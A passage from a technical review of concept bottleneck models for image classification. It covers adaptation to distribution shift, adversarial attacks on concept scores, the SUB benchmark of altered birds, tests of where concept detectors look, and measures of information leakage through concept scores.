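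| Test | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM, before | Post-hoc CBM, after | Label-free CBM, before | Label-free CBM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 46.2 | 62.7 |
| Metashift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 93.7 | 83.7 | 93.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 93.2 |

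Without adaptation, both concept models trailed the linear probe on every test except Metashift. The post-hoc CBM scored 32% on Waterbirds, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its concept list covered nature, colors and textures but nothing specific to birds, so the model could hardly avoid using the background.

Adaptation improved both concept models on every test, by 1 to 29 points. But it trains them on labels guessed by the two black-box classifiers, so they mostly learn to imitate those classifiers. After adaptation, they scored within 3 points of the better black box on every test. A third concept model, in which an algorithm learns the concepts to maximize accuracy, beat both black boxes on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation. Adaptation lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1%.

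Choi and colleagues also ran the method with the correct labels instead of guessed ones, as an upper bound. The post-hoc CBM then reached 97.3% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with only 66.0% on clean images before adaptation. It predicts the same images it has just adapted to, so it can largely copy the labels it is given.

Adaptation didn't make the model ignore the background on Waterbirds either. Afterwards, the model treated land concepts as evidence for "waterbird", the new misleading link. But three of the five added directions matched the words "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which were missing from the original list.

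Moving the concept directions helped most with corruptions and the new hospital, while retraining the label predictor helped most when backgrounds changed. Using only the step that suited the shift sometimes worked better than using them all, but a user would need to know what kind of shift had occurred to choose it.

The method also needs black-box classifiers that still work on the new images. For the corruption tests, Choi and colleagues chose the second of five severities because CLIP was too inaccurate at the fifth to provide useful labels. On Metashift images with the strongest Gaussian noise, moving the concept directions and retraining the label predictor lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

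Before adaptation, however, the post-hoc CBM beat the linear probe on these noisy images by 5.5 points (89.0% against 83.5%), and by 13 points in worst-class accuracy, although the two were about equal on clean images. This is one dataset with two classes, and Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet and birds, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The third model, which learns its concepts, led the probe by more on CIFAR-100-C (72.3% against 55.3%), but it led by just as much on clean images.

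### Deliberate attacks on concept scores

An attacker can mislead a network by making a barely visible change to an image. With a concept model, the attacker can target the answer or the explanation. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) was the first systematic study of such attacks on CBMs. According to Sinha and Zhang's summary, the attacks removed a concept from the model's explanation, added one, or did both, without changing the predicted label. A doctor using such a model could see the right diagnosis with false reasons for it. Training on attacked images made the models less vulnerable.

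However, *Interpretable but Fragile?*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, cites a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues in which CBMs kept more of their accuracy than end-to-end networks under weak and moderate attacks, especially when the CBMs were trained sequentially. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns the concepts rather than the answer. Many different sets of concept scores lead to the same answer, so the scores can change a lot without changing it.

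In experiments with generated bird images, this second team found that the number of concepts changed in an image poorly predicted whether the model's answer changed. The size of the change in the model's concept scores was a better predictor. The team also computed guarantees by adding random noise to an image's hidden description many times and taking a majority vote. With a larger majority, the answer provably withstands a larger change. Whether the concept model or the standard network got the stronger guarantee depended on how similar the classes were and how many concepts the model used, even within one dataset.

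Robustness also depends on the type of attack. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examined a manipulation that fools prototype networks, which explain an answer by comparing parts of an image with learned examples. The manipulation doesn't work on an ordinary CBM, because the concept labels restrict what each unit can learn. The paper suggests that an attacker would need a more elaborate method, such as targeting the vectors in a CEM or the automated steps that generate and label concepts.

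## Do concept detectors recognise the named thing in new combinations?

A blue jay has a blue crown, but an image generator can draw one with a yellow crown. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) showed such a picture to a concept bottleneck model trained on CUB. The model still predicted exactly the attributes it had learned for blue jays, including a blue crown.

Concept detectors trained on bird photographs usually miss a familiar attribute on an unfamiliar bird. They respond to the change more often than the blue jay example suggests, though, and detectors trained on more varied combinations seem to do much better. Unlike a new background or a blurry lens, this kind of shift changes the named property itself, and a concept layer should be good at detecting such a change.

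### Changing one attribute at a time

SUB, short for Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), contains 38,400 generated images of 33 CUB species. Each image shows a bird with one attribute replaced by one of 32 others, such as a white wing or a spotted breast. Some pairings of species and attribute didn't work, which left 768 pairs with 50 images each.

If you prompt an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues got around this by generating two images in parallel, one from a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other from a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown, which is easy to draw. Both images start from the same random noise, and the generator removes a little of it at each step. Before each removal, the method compares the two predictions of what noise to remove, averages them where they are similar,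 and leaves them unchanged where they differ. At first it averages everything, so the images share a layout, but by the end they develop separately. The method keeps the first image, which shows the altered blue jay, and discards the second.

For each pairing, the researchers generated 500 images, used another AI model to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence. Volunteers then checked samples, and the researchers dropped attributes and pairings that often looked wrong. On the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual list of 112 CUB attributes, the volunteers judged 98.9% of the labels correct. CUB's own labels are much worse, since the crowdworker who looked at the photograph marked one of these 17 attributes only 57.5% of the time when the species list said the bird had it.

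### Finding the new attribute and dropping the old one

Bader and colleagues report two scores. The first is how often the model reports the new attribute, here the yellow crown. The second is how often it correctly stops reporting the old one, the blue crown. The table gives both in percent, next to concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs:

| Model | New attribute reported | Old attribute no longer reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
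|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 40.8 | 51.6 | 96.7 |
| Joint CBM | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.9 |
| CBM with a separate network per concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 87.2 | 81.3 |
| Independent CBM, instance-level labels | 32.8 | 73.6 | 85.3 |
| Joint CBM, instance-level labels | 27.1 | 67.1 | 86.0 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 82.5 |

The best model finds the new attribute less than half the time, while people find it in 94% of cases. (People chose from a list of options and the models answered yes or no for each attribute, but that can't explain much of the gap.)

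The two scores trade off because a detector reports a concept only when its output exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it find more yellow crowns but also report more blue crowns that aren't there. A detector that never reports anything scores 0% on the first score and 100% on the second. The model with a separate network for each concept behaves almost exactly like this, yet it gets 79.4% concept accuracy on CUB because most attributes are absent from most birds. CBMs that Bader and colleagues trained on labels weighted by the annotators' confidence showed a milder version of this pattern, with 6 to 13% on the first score and 92 to 94% on the second.

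The CEM's lead should be treated with some caution for the same reason. Its 81.3% on CUB is barely better than reporting no concepts at all, whereas Saralajew and colleagues got 94.9% from a CEM trained on class-level labels, so the CEM in this test may not be typical.

### Are the detectors worse than chance?

Bader and colleagues say that every CBM they tested detects the new attribute less often than random chance, which they set at 50%. That is a strange baseline for rare attributes, because a sensible detector of yellow crowns, for example, would return a negative result for most birds.

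A detector that ignores the image and outputs yes with probability p scores p on the new attribute and 1 − p on the old one, so its two scores add up to 100% for any p. The CEM's scores add up to 133%, which is clearly better than guessing. The independent CBM's add up to 92% and the joint CBM's to 88%, so both report the missing blue crown more often than the visible yellow one (48% against 41% for the independent CBM). The comparison is rough, since a detector that guesses could use a different p for each attribute.

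A better baseline would be the same detectors' rate of false alarms on unaltered birds. The paper doesn't give that rate, but its other figures limit it. On CUB photographs, the independent CBM is wrong about 4.1% of the time on the attributes used in SUB. The model that reports almost nothing is right 78.3% of the time on them, so they must be absent in about 78% of cases. Even if every error were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be only about

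$$\frac{4.1}{78.3} \approx 5\%.$$

On the altered birds, the same model reports the new attribute 41% of the time. By a similar calculation, it finds at least four fifths of the attributes on the species lists in ordinary photographs, but it reports the old attribute in only 48% of altered birds. So the model responds to the alteration. If it had always recalled the blue jay's list, it would never have reported the new attribute or dropped the old one.

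This doesn't show that the model bases its prediction on the crown. An altered blue jay may look a bit like some other species, and a model that mistakes it for that species could predict a yellow crown because that species' list includes one.

### How much is due to the generated images?

Some of the failure could come from the images being synthetic. The CBMs had learned only from photographs, and differences that people don't notice can cause a network to make errors. This could happen even though people see the new attributes easily and the filtering favored images in which they are obvious. The test lacked a control set of generated birds with nothing replaced. If the detectors did badly on those as well, we should attribute the failure to the generator.

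The researchers kept only the 33 species for which a separate bird classifier recognized all 20 ordinary generated images, which is partly reassuring. After the alterations, however, volunteers often found the species hard to recognize. Only 10 of the 33 species were recognizable in over 90% of the images they checked, and 6 were recognizable in half or fewer. Many images therefore differ from the original bird in more than one way.

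CLIP and similar models help to separate the explanations because they were trained on large collections of captioned images, with no species lists to memorize. Bader and colleagues tested six of them on choosing among the options for each body part, or "none". The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% expected from guessing and 92.4% for people. The six models chose the old attribute in 18 to 27% of images, two to three times as often as guessing would. Species lists therefore can't be the whole explanation. Either image models in general have trouble separating these details from the rest of the bird, or the generated images cause errors in all of them.

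### Reading the concepts off the species

For CBMs, the species lists do offer an easy shortcut. With class-level labels, an encoder can simply recognize the species, s(x), and recall that species' list of concepts, L:

$$g(x) = L(s(x)).$$

Its concept errors then come only from mistaking one species for another:

$$\text{concept error} = \text{species error} \times \text{average share of concepts on which the confused lists differ}.$$

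The joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues misclassified 19.9% of species and got 3.1% of concepts wrong. An encoder that only identified the species and then output that species' list of concepts would have the same two error rates if the lists for the species it confused differed on about 17 of the 112 concepts, which is plausible for similar birds. The model's high concept accuracy is therefore not evidence against this kind of lookup, though it doesn't prove that the model works this way.

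Training even penalizes a detector for looking at the named part when that part is hidden. If a branch hides a crow's legs, a detector that looks for black legs finds none, but the label marks them as present. Since the class-level labels match the crowdworkers' marks only about 82% of the time, Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model with much higher concept accuracy must be predicting concepts that aren't visible in the image. In Bader and colleagues' table, people also score 82.5% on CUB, 14 points below the CBMs, though they easily beat the CBMs on SUB.

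### Where the detectors look

Doubts about what concept detectors respond to predate SUB. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. In both joint and independent CBMs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues cautioned that saliency methods may not suit concept models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, and that a model could judge the length of a bird's bill without seeing the bill.

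Covering part of the image is a more direct test. If a detector for tail color uses the tail, hiding the tail should change its score a lot, and hiding the head should change it very little. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tried this on photographs and report the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model and dataset | Named part hidden | Another part hidden |
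|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On birds, the choice of which part to hide made almost no difference. On everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the CBM did somewhat better.

The black patches in this test are unnatural, but filling them with an average color gave similar results. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the parts instead and got a similar result for a CEM. Its concept scores fell by 0.034 when they blurred the relevant part and by 0.031 when they blurred an unrelated one. Blurring the relevant part still changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the prediction could change while the concept scores meant to explain it stayed nearly the same. These tests use real photographs, so SUB's results are harder to dismiss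 as a quirk of generated images.

A third method uses the locations of 15 body parts that CUB provides for each photograph. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) located the point in the image that contributed most to each concept score and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around it. Their trustworthiness score is the share of cases in which the named part lies inside the box. For ordinary CBMs built on eight different image networks, this score ranged from 12% to 26%. In one photograph, removing the bird's entire head lowered the predicted probability of a gray forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%. Alshami and colleagues (2026) found that concept scores in newer concept models are still only weakly tied to the right part of the image.

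### Concepts that always come together

A model can't learn to tell two concepts apart if they always appear together, even when the labels are accurate. According to Bader and colleagues, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher showed in 2023 that CBMs have trouble classifying attributes when the concepts are highly correlated. Training a separate network for each concept was meant to help, since a detector that shares no weights with the others should be less likely to use their cues. In SUB, however, this version marked almost no concepts as present.

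Raman and colleagues give a formula for how well a detector can do without looking at its own concept. Suppose it knows s other concept values that serve as clues. Each clue occurs in at least a share β of images, and when it occurs, it predicts the missing concept with an error of at most α. Then some detector that uses only the clues has

$$\text{error} \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues, each present in 30% of images and wrong 2% of the time, the error bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%. A detector could be right about "yellow crown" 95% of the time without using the crown. The formula assumes the clues occur independently, which is too optimistic for birds because their features tend to occur together, and ten clues that always occur together help no more than one.

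If correlation is the problem, more varied training data should help. Raman and colleagues tested this by removing some concept combinations from the training data and measuring how much a concept's score could differ between two images with the same true value for that concept. Training on more combinations reduced this difference for drawings of simple shapes, bird photographs and everyday scenes.

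The most encouraging result comes from playing cards. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, generated pictures of three cards, with one concept for each of the 52 cards in the deck. When they dealt the cards at random, 70 to 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts came from the correct card, compared with 30 to 40% in a network trained without concept labels. (With three cards in each picture, spreading the evidence evenly would give 33%.)

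This CBM also got 99.9% of concepts right. If that figure is for the held-out pictures, about 70% of them showed combinations the model had never seen, because there are 22,100 possible hands and only 7,000 training pictures. A model that called every card absent would score 94%, but 99.9% means an error in only about one picture in 30. An ordinary CBM can apparently recognize named things in new combinations when the training data let it tell them apart.

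Furby and colleagues then gave each type of hand a fixed set of three cards, which made the labels class-level. For most concepts, the model stopped using the right card to make its prediction. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the data didn't show which picture went with which name. The four of clubs appeared with different cards in different hands, and the model still learned to use that card to predict its concept. Every label was accurate, so the lack of variety in card combinations was enough to cause the problem.

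Cards are far easier than medical images. On chest X-rays with instance-level labels, the same researchers found clearly different saliency maps for different findings, but even for the best concept, less than 40% of the positive evidence lay inside the region radiologists had outlined. When they restricted the data so that every image in a class had the same findings, the maps for all the findings in an image looked alike.

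### Labeling each photograph separately

On birds, instance-level labels help a little. Saralajew and colleagues trained their patch-restricted model with each kind of label and checked whether the patch behind each concept score was near the named part. With class-level labels, it was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With instance-level labels, the figure fell to 59% for heads and rose to 46% for bodies, but was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. On a stricter test, the patch had to be closer to the named part than to another part with the same kind of attribute. Instance-level labels raised that score from 52% to 57%, where guessing would give about 50%.

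The SUB results are similar. With instance-level labels, the independent CBM wrongly reported the old attribute in 26% of images instead of 48%, but it also detected the new one less often (33% against 41%). Its rates of correctly rejecting the old attribute and detecting the new one add up to 106% instead of 92%. Guessing would give 100%, so the model is slightly better than chance instead of slightly worse.

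Noise in the crowdworkers' marks probably limits the gain. The gain is also limited because relabeling doesn't create new combinations. A separate label for each photograph can record that a blue jay's crown is hidden, but no photograph in CUB shows a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Researchers can control the combinations in synthetic data. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) offer a generator that draws cartoon robots with nine body parts, including a head that can be round or square. A researcher can set how often each combination occurs or leave one foot shape out of training. This makes it possible to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data, which is hard with CUB, a dataset the team found in 72 of 123 papers on concept models published since 2020.

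### Training detectors to look at the right part

Another approach is to tie each concept to the correct part of the image. Huang and colleagues built a CBM that compares small regions of an image with learned examples of parts. Extra training terms keep its internal map aligned with the image and push concepts about different parts toward different regions. This method raised the trustworthiness score to between 42 and 71% without location labels and had little effect on accuracy.

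A later comparison did not reproduce that improvement. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on CUB with a different image network. The model scored 27.6%, while an ordinary sequential CBM scored 56.2%. The two papers also located the models' evidence differently. Huang and colleagues used learned examples for their own model and a general-purpose method for the older ones, while Yan and colleagues used a general-purpose method for all of them. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even the ranking of models can reverse.

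Location labels have a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues' own model, EA-CBM, computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages it to get the concept score. In training, it also receives the outline or location of the named part. One training term matches the features of that region to the right concept. Another rewards evidence inside the region and penalizes evidence outside it. A third rewards the model if blurring the named part of an image lowers the concept score more than blurring another part does.

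On CUB, these terms raised the trustworthiness score from 17.8% to 98.4%. The box covers about 16% of the image, so the score without them was close to chance. Yet the model without them had slightly higher average precision on concepts (32.8 against 32.0) and slightly higher accuracy on species (86.2% against 85.9%), so neither figure indicates which model used the right part of the image.

The score of 98.4% is somewhat inflated, because the box counts near misses as hits. The map can also be misleading. The features at one position in this image network include information from the rest of the picture, so a strong response at the tail could still come from the head. The third training term addresses this. In a separate test, removing the named part lowered concept scores by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with the term and 0.10 to 0.84 without it, depending on the dataset.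 Removing a different part lowered them by at most 0.21, with or without the term.

A model may not need many location labels, which are expensive to collect. With concept labels and locations for only 5% of training images, EA-CBM still beat the best of the other models by 29 points on CUB. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird attribute to a body part in advance and trains the model to attend to that part. With part locations for well under 1% of training images, the model's pointing accuracy was about three quarters of what it was with full labeling, and its species accuracy was almost the same.

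Yan and colleagues' tests use images much like those in training, so they don't show whether better localization helps with new combinations. A detector confined to a blue jay's crown could still learn the distinctive shape of the crest instead of its color, because the crest is blue in every training photograph. SUB's yellow-crowned blue jays would be a good test of whether it had.

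## How does a concept layer leak information it does not name?

A concept layer leaks mostly through the exact values of its scores. A user would read a score of either 0.9 or 0.7 as meaning that a bird has black wings, but the label predictor can use the difference between them, which may depend on the species, the pose or the background. Rounding each score to present or absent removes this difference, though the label predictor can still identify the answer from a pattern of rounded scores.

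Leakage is a separate problem from using the wrong part of the image. A detector for black tails may correctly rely on the tail and still pass on a number that also reflects the lighting. Another may wrongly rely on the head but pass on only a yes or no.

### Measuring a leak

The usual measures rely on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H. If two classes are equally common, the uncertainty about the class y is 1 bit, or one yes/no question. The mutual information between a score s and the class is

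$$I(s; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid s),$$

where H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. It is 0 if the score is unrelated to the class, and H(y) if the score determines the class.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the answer in a concept score:

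$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information in one concept score about another:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

Here N is mutual information rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Both formulas subtract the information already present in the true concepts. Black wings are real evidence for a crow and often occur with a black tail, so only information beyond these associations counts as a leak.

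As an example, take a concept that is equally common in two equally frequent classes, with these scores:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Concept absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, concept accuracy is perfect. The true concept is unrelated to the class, so I(c; y) is 0. But each of the four scores occurs in only one class, so the score determines the class and I(ĉ; y) is 1 bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, its maximum. Rounding the scores gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which match the true concept, so CTL falls to 0.

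CTL stays at 1 even with much smaller gaps between scores, such as when 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.99 and 0.98, and 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.02 and 0.01. The average cross-entropy loss on the concepts falls from 0.23 to 0.015, so a model can leak everything about the class while predicting the concepts almost perfectly.

The label predictor may be unable to use the leak even when CTL is high. A linear predictor given only this score has a single cutoff, so it classifies at most three quarters of the images correctly. If a second unit outputs the true concept c, however, the predictor can compute ĉ − 0.6c. In the table, this is 0.3 for class A and 0.1 for class B, so the predictor can classify every image correctly.

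### Useful scores from useless concepts

Early work attributed leakage to joint training, in which the error on the answer also shapes the concept scores. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested training the encoder without the answers. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this isn't enough to prevent leakage.

Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and a predictor given the true concept values could only guess. With sequential training, the model still got 69% right.

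This works because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the detector's boundary, and therefore on where it lies among the other images. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone predicted odd or even correctly 86% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones. They cut the space of possible images with random planes and labeled each image by which side it fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

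| Random concepts | Accuracy from true yes/no labels (%) | Accuracy from soft scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network given the pixels got 99% accuracy. The gap between the two columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. The true concept values contain the information behind the accuracy in the first column, so that accuracy isn't leakage in the strict sense. But it shows that rounding can't guarantee a sensible explanation. With enough concepts, a label predictor connected to all of them can predict the label from patterns in the answers to meaningless questions.

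Another of their experiments left out a concept. The label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have different signs, which happens half the time, the third number decides the label, so the two true concepts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. (The paper puts the limit at about 83%, which seems to be an error.) Jointly trained models got over 90%. Each of the two concept scores predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUROC of about 0.75, where a score with no information about that number would get 0.5.

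Adding a third, unnamed unit didn't fix this. The unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named scores still carried information about it. A side channel therefore doesn't necessarily prevent leakage through the named concepts.

### Does the concept loss create a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training loss never imposes a bottleneck. It rewards each unit Z_j for containing the information needed to predict concept C_j, which means raising I(Z_j; C_j). It sets no limit on

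$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information about the input X that remains in the unit once the concept's true value is known. They point out that, in the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still satisfy the concept objective.

In the usual setup, a unit's score is a probability, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when that score equals the actual probability of the concept given the image. An optimal encoder therefore could not add any other information to the score. In practice, training stops before that point, and the loss is nearly the same for scores of 0.98 and 0.99. Joint training can also make concept scores slightly less accurate if that improves the final answer enough. Even the optimal probability can leak information, because a half-hidden wing might get 0.8 and a fully visible one 0.99, which reveals something about the pose.

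Experiments on two image datasets suggest that a concept layer can leak information it does not name. On Shapes3D, a set of pictures of simple objects in a room, models had to classify the object's shape, which wasn't among their concepts. A CBM was right 100% of the time. An autoregressive CBM, which predicts the concepts one after another and passes on only yes/no values, was right 29.7% of the time, where guessing among the four shapes would give 25%. On MPI3D, a similar dataset of objects held by a robot arm, the CBM scored 99.9% and the autoregressive CBM scored 24.2%.

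The autoregressive design comes from *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022). According to Almudévar and colleagues, that paper traced leakage to tasks where the concepts don't fully determine the answer, and introduced hard models that predict the answer from yes/no concept values.

Almudévar and colleagues also looked for leaked information that was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, they measured how much of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation the layer removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The layer removed 21% in the CBM, 41% in a CEM and 43% in an ordinary network. For an irrelevant property in MPI3D, the figures were 7%, 16% and 11%. Some leaked information is therefore left over from the image, so pressure to predict the answer can't be the only cause.

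### What makes leakage worse

Parisini and colleagues measured leakage while changing one part of a model at a time. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage, but never to zero. Beyond a certain weight, the models learned the task poorly, and leakage sometimes rose again.

Models that passed raw scores to the label predictor leaked more than models that passed probabilities. Converting raw scores to probabilities squeezes large values together. Scores of 3.9 and 4.6, for example, become 0.98 and 0.99, which are much harder for the label predictor to tell apart. Mahinpei and colleagues saw a similar effect on an artificial dataset, where a sequential model got 95.9% with raw outputs and 89.5% with outputs between 0 and 1. The true concept labels alone gave 74.5%.

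Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 settings that Parisini and colleagues tried, as expected if the remaining scores make up for the missing ones. Using a label predictor too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 settings. For example, a species might have either black wings or a long beak, but never both. A linear predictor can't express this rule using two clean yes/no concepts, so joint training may write the combination into one score. That score then leaks even though it contains nothing beyond the two named properties.

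In a CEM, the leak is mostly in the vectors behind the displayed probabilities, which the user can't see. As Parisini and colleagues increased the weight on the concepts, the probabilities became cleaner, but the vectors held more information about other concepts. They also cite an earlier result that removing up to 90% of the concepts from a CEM trained on CUB hardly changed its accuracy.

They found another leakage route specific to models like CEMs, which receive corrections during training. A correction selects one of a concept's two vectors, "present" or "absent". The model can therefore learn to put more information about the class in whichever vector the correct answer selects. They call this alignment leakage and found it on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on the other three datasets. Where it occurs, a correction can improve the prediction even if the concept itself matters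 little.

The label predictor can also use concepts that should be irrelevant. It usually connects every concept to every class, so a score for leg color can influence a decision that should depend only on the beak. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate cause of leakage and let a designer specify which concepts may affect which classes. For example, in a clothing dataset, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on only one concept, "Tops".

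A model can leak information even when its concept and task accuracy are high. In one comparison by Parisini and colleagues, two models each had 99% concept accuracy and 99% task accuracy. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, while the other fell 30 points short. Across models, CTL predicted the size of this shortfall moderately well, with correlations of 0.49 on skin images, 0.72 on CUB and 0.84 on artificial shapes.

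### Training on shuffled concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) used a simpler test. Before training, Park shuffled the concept labels so that each image got another image's labels. The labels kept their usual frequencies and combinations but had no connection to the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a hard CBM fell from 62.0% to 1.0%, exactly chance. The label-free CBM got 65.3%, about the same as the 64.8% it got with properly matched concepts. (It has no human labels, so Park shuffled the CLIP scores it learns from and turned off the step that deletes badly learned concepts.)

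With shuffled targets, the label-free CBM's concept layer computes more or less arbitrary mixtures of the image features. Enough of these mixtures together preserve most of the information in the features, as expected from Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument about random mixtures. The model also rescales its concept scores before passing them to the label predictor, which probably helps by magnifying small differences.

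The test shows that the model could reach the same accuracy without its concepts, so accuracy is no evidence that the concepts matter. It doesn't prove that the properly trained model ignores them. Park's other test suggests that the properly trained model depends on something other than its concepts. Setting all the concepts to their correct values raised the hard CBM's accuracy but sharply lowered the label-free CBM's. That drop is harder to interpret because the label-free model has no natural value for "present", so Park had to use the average score of training images with the same concept label.

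### Which concept values are the true ones?

Two other measures of leakage use the whole concept list at once. In one, Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. On PartImageNet, that predictor is only about 12% accurate, so the soft models that reach 71 to 75% leak about 60 percentage points.

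Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

the information about the answer that the predicted concepts add once the true ones are known. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, most reliably when the classifiers used decision trees. A few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity. The study leaves real datasets to future work.

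This measure can differ from CTL. Suppose the answer depends only on whether a bird has a long beak, and the score for "black wing" also encodes beak length. The wing score then has a high CTL, but the leak as Makonnen and colleagues measure it is zero, because the true concept list already includes the beak.

On CUB, measured leakage depends on which concept labels are treated as true. With the usual class-level labels, each species has its own list of concepts, and Parisini and colleagues' label predictor identified every species correctly from the true lists. Because the list already determines the species, both whole-list measures give zero leakage for every model. If the crowdworkers' marks on each photograph are treated as the true concepts instead, the best classifier gets 37.5% accuracy from them, and a CBM with 73% accuracy appears to leak about 35 percentage points.

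### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In an audit of CUB published in October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues tried to find the source of those extra points. Keeping only the marks that workers were certain about raises the agreement between individual marks and species lists only from 82% to 84%, so hesitant workers aren't the main reason for the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a property in the photograph that the species list marks as absent. This can happen when, for example, only the males have a red crown and the majority vote removes it from the list. In the rest, the list includes a property that the worker didn't see.

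Reported accuracies above 70% could come from information that bypasses the concept scores or from information about the species inside them. To separate these, the researchers froze each model and trained a new linear classifier to predict the species from its concept scores alone. The table shows species accuracy in percent:

| Model | Training labels | Model's own answer | From soft scores | From rounded scores |
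|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Species lists | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM | Species lists | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM | Individual marks | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM | Individual marks | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

With species lists, the CEM's answers were 7 points more accurate than its visible scores could explain, and with individual marks the gap was 15 points. Classifiers trained on its vectors recovered all or most of these gaps. The CBM's gaps were smaller and may come partly from how its label predictor was trained.

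With species lists, rounding the scores lowered accuracy by less than a point. The rounded scores still identified the species, since the model had learned to output that species' list. The researchers also rounded a CEM's scores and chose the species only by whose list matched best, which was right 70.5% of the time. Hard concepts stop a score from carrying extra information, but the model can still recognize the species first and fill in its concepts afterwards.

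With individual marks, rounding lowered accuracy by 5 points for the CBM and 13 for the CEM, so the exact values carried more information there. With rounded scores, the CBM still reached 52.1%, well above the 37.5% from the marks themselves. This gap isn't necessarily a leak, because a model trained on thousands of photographs can average out the workers' disagreements and give cleaner concept values than any single worker.

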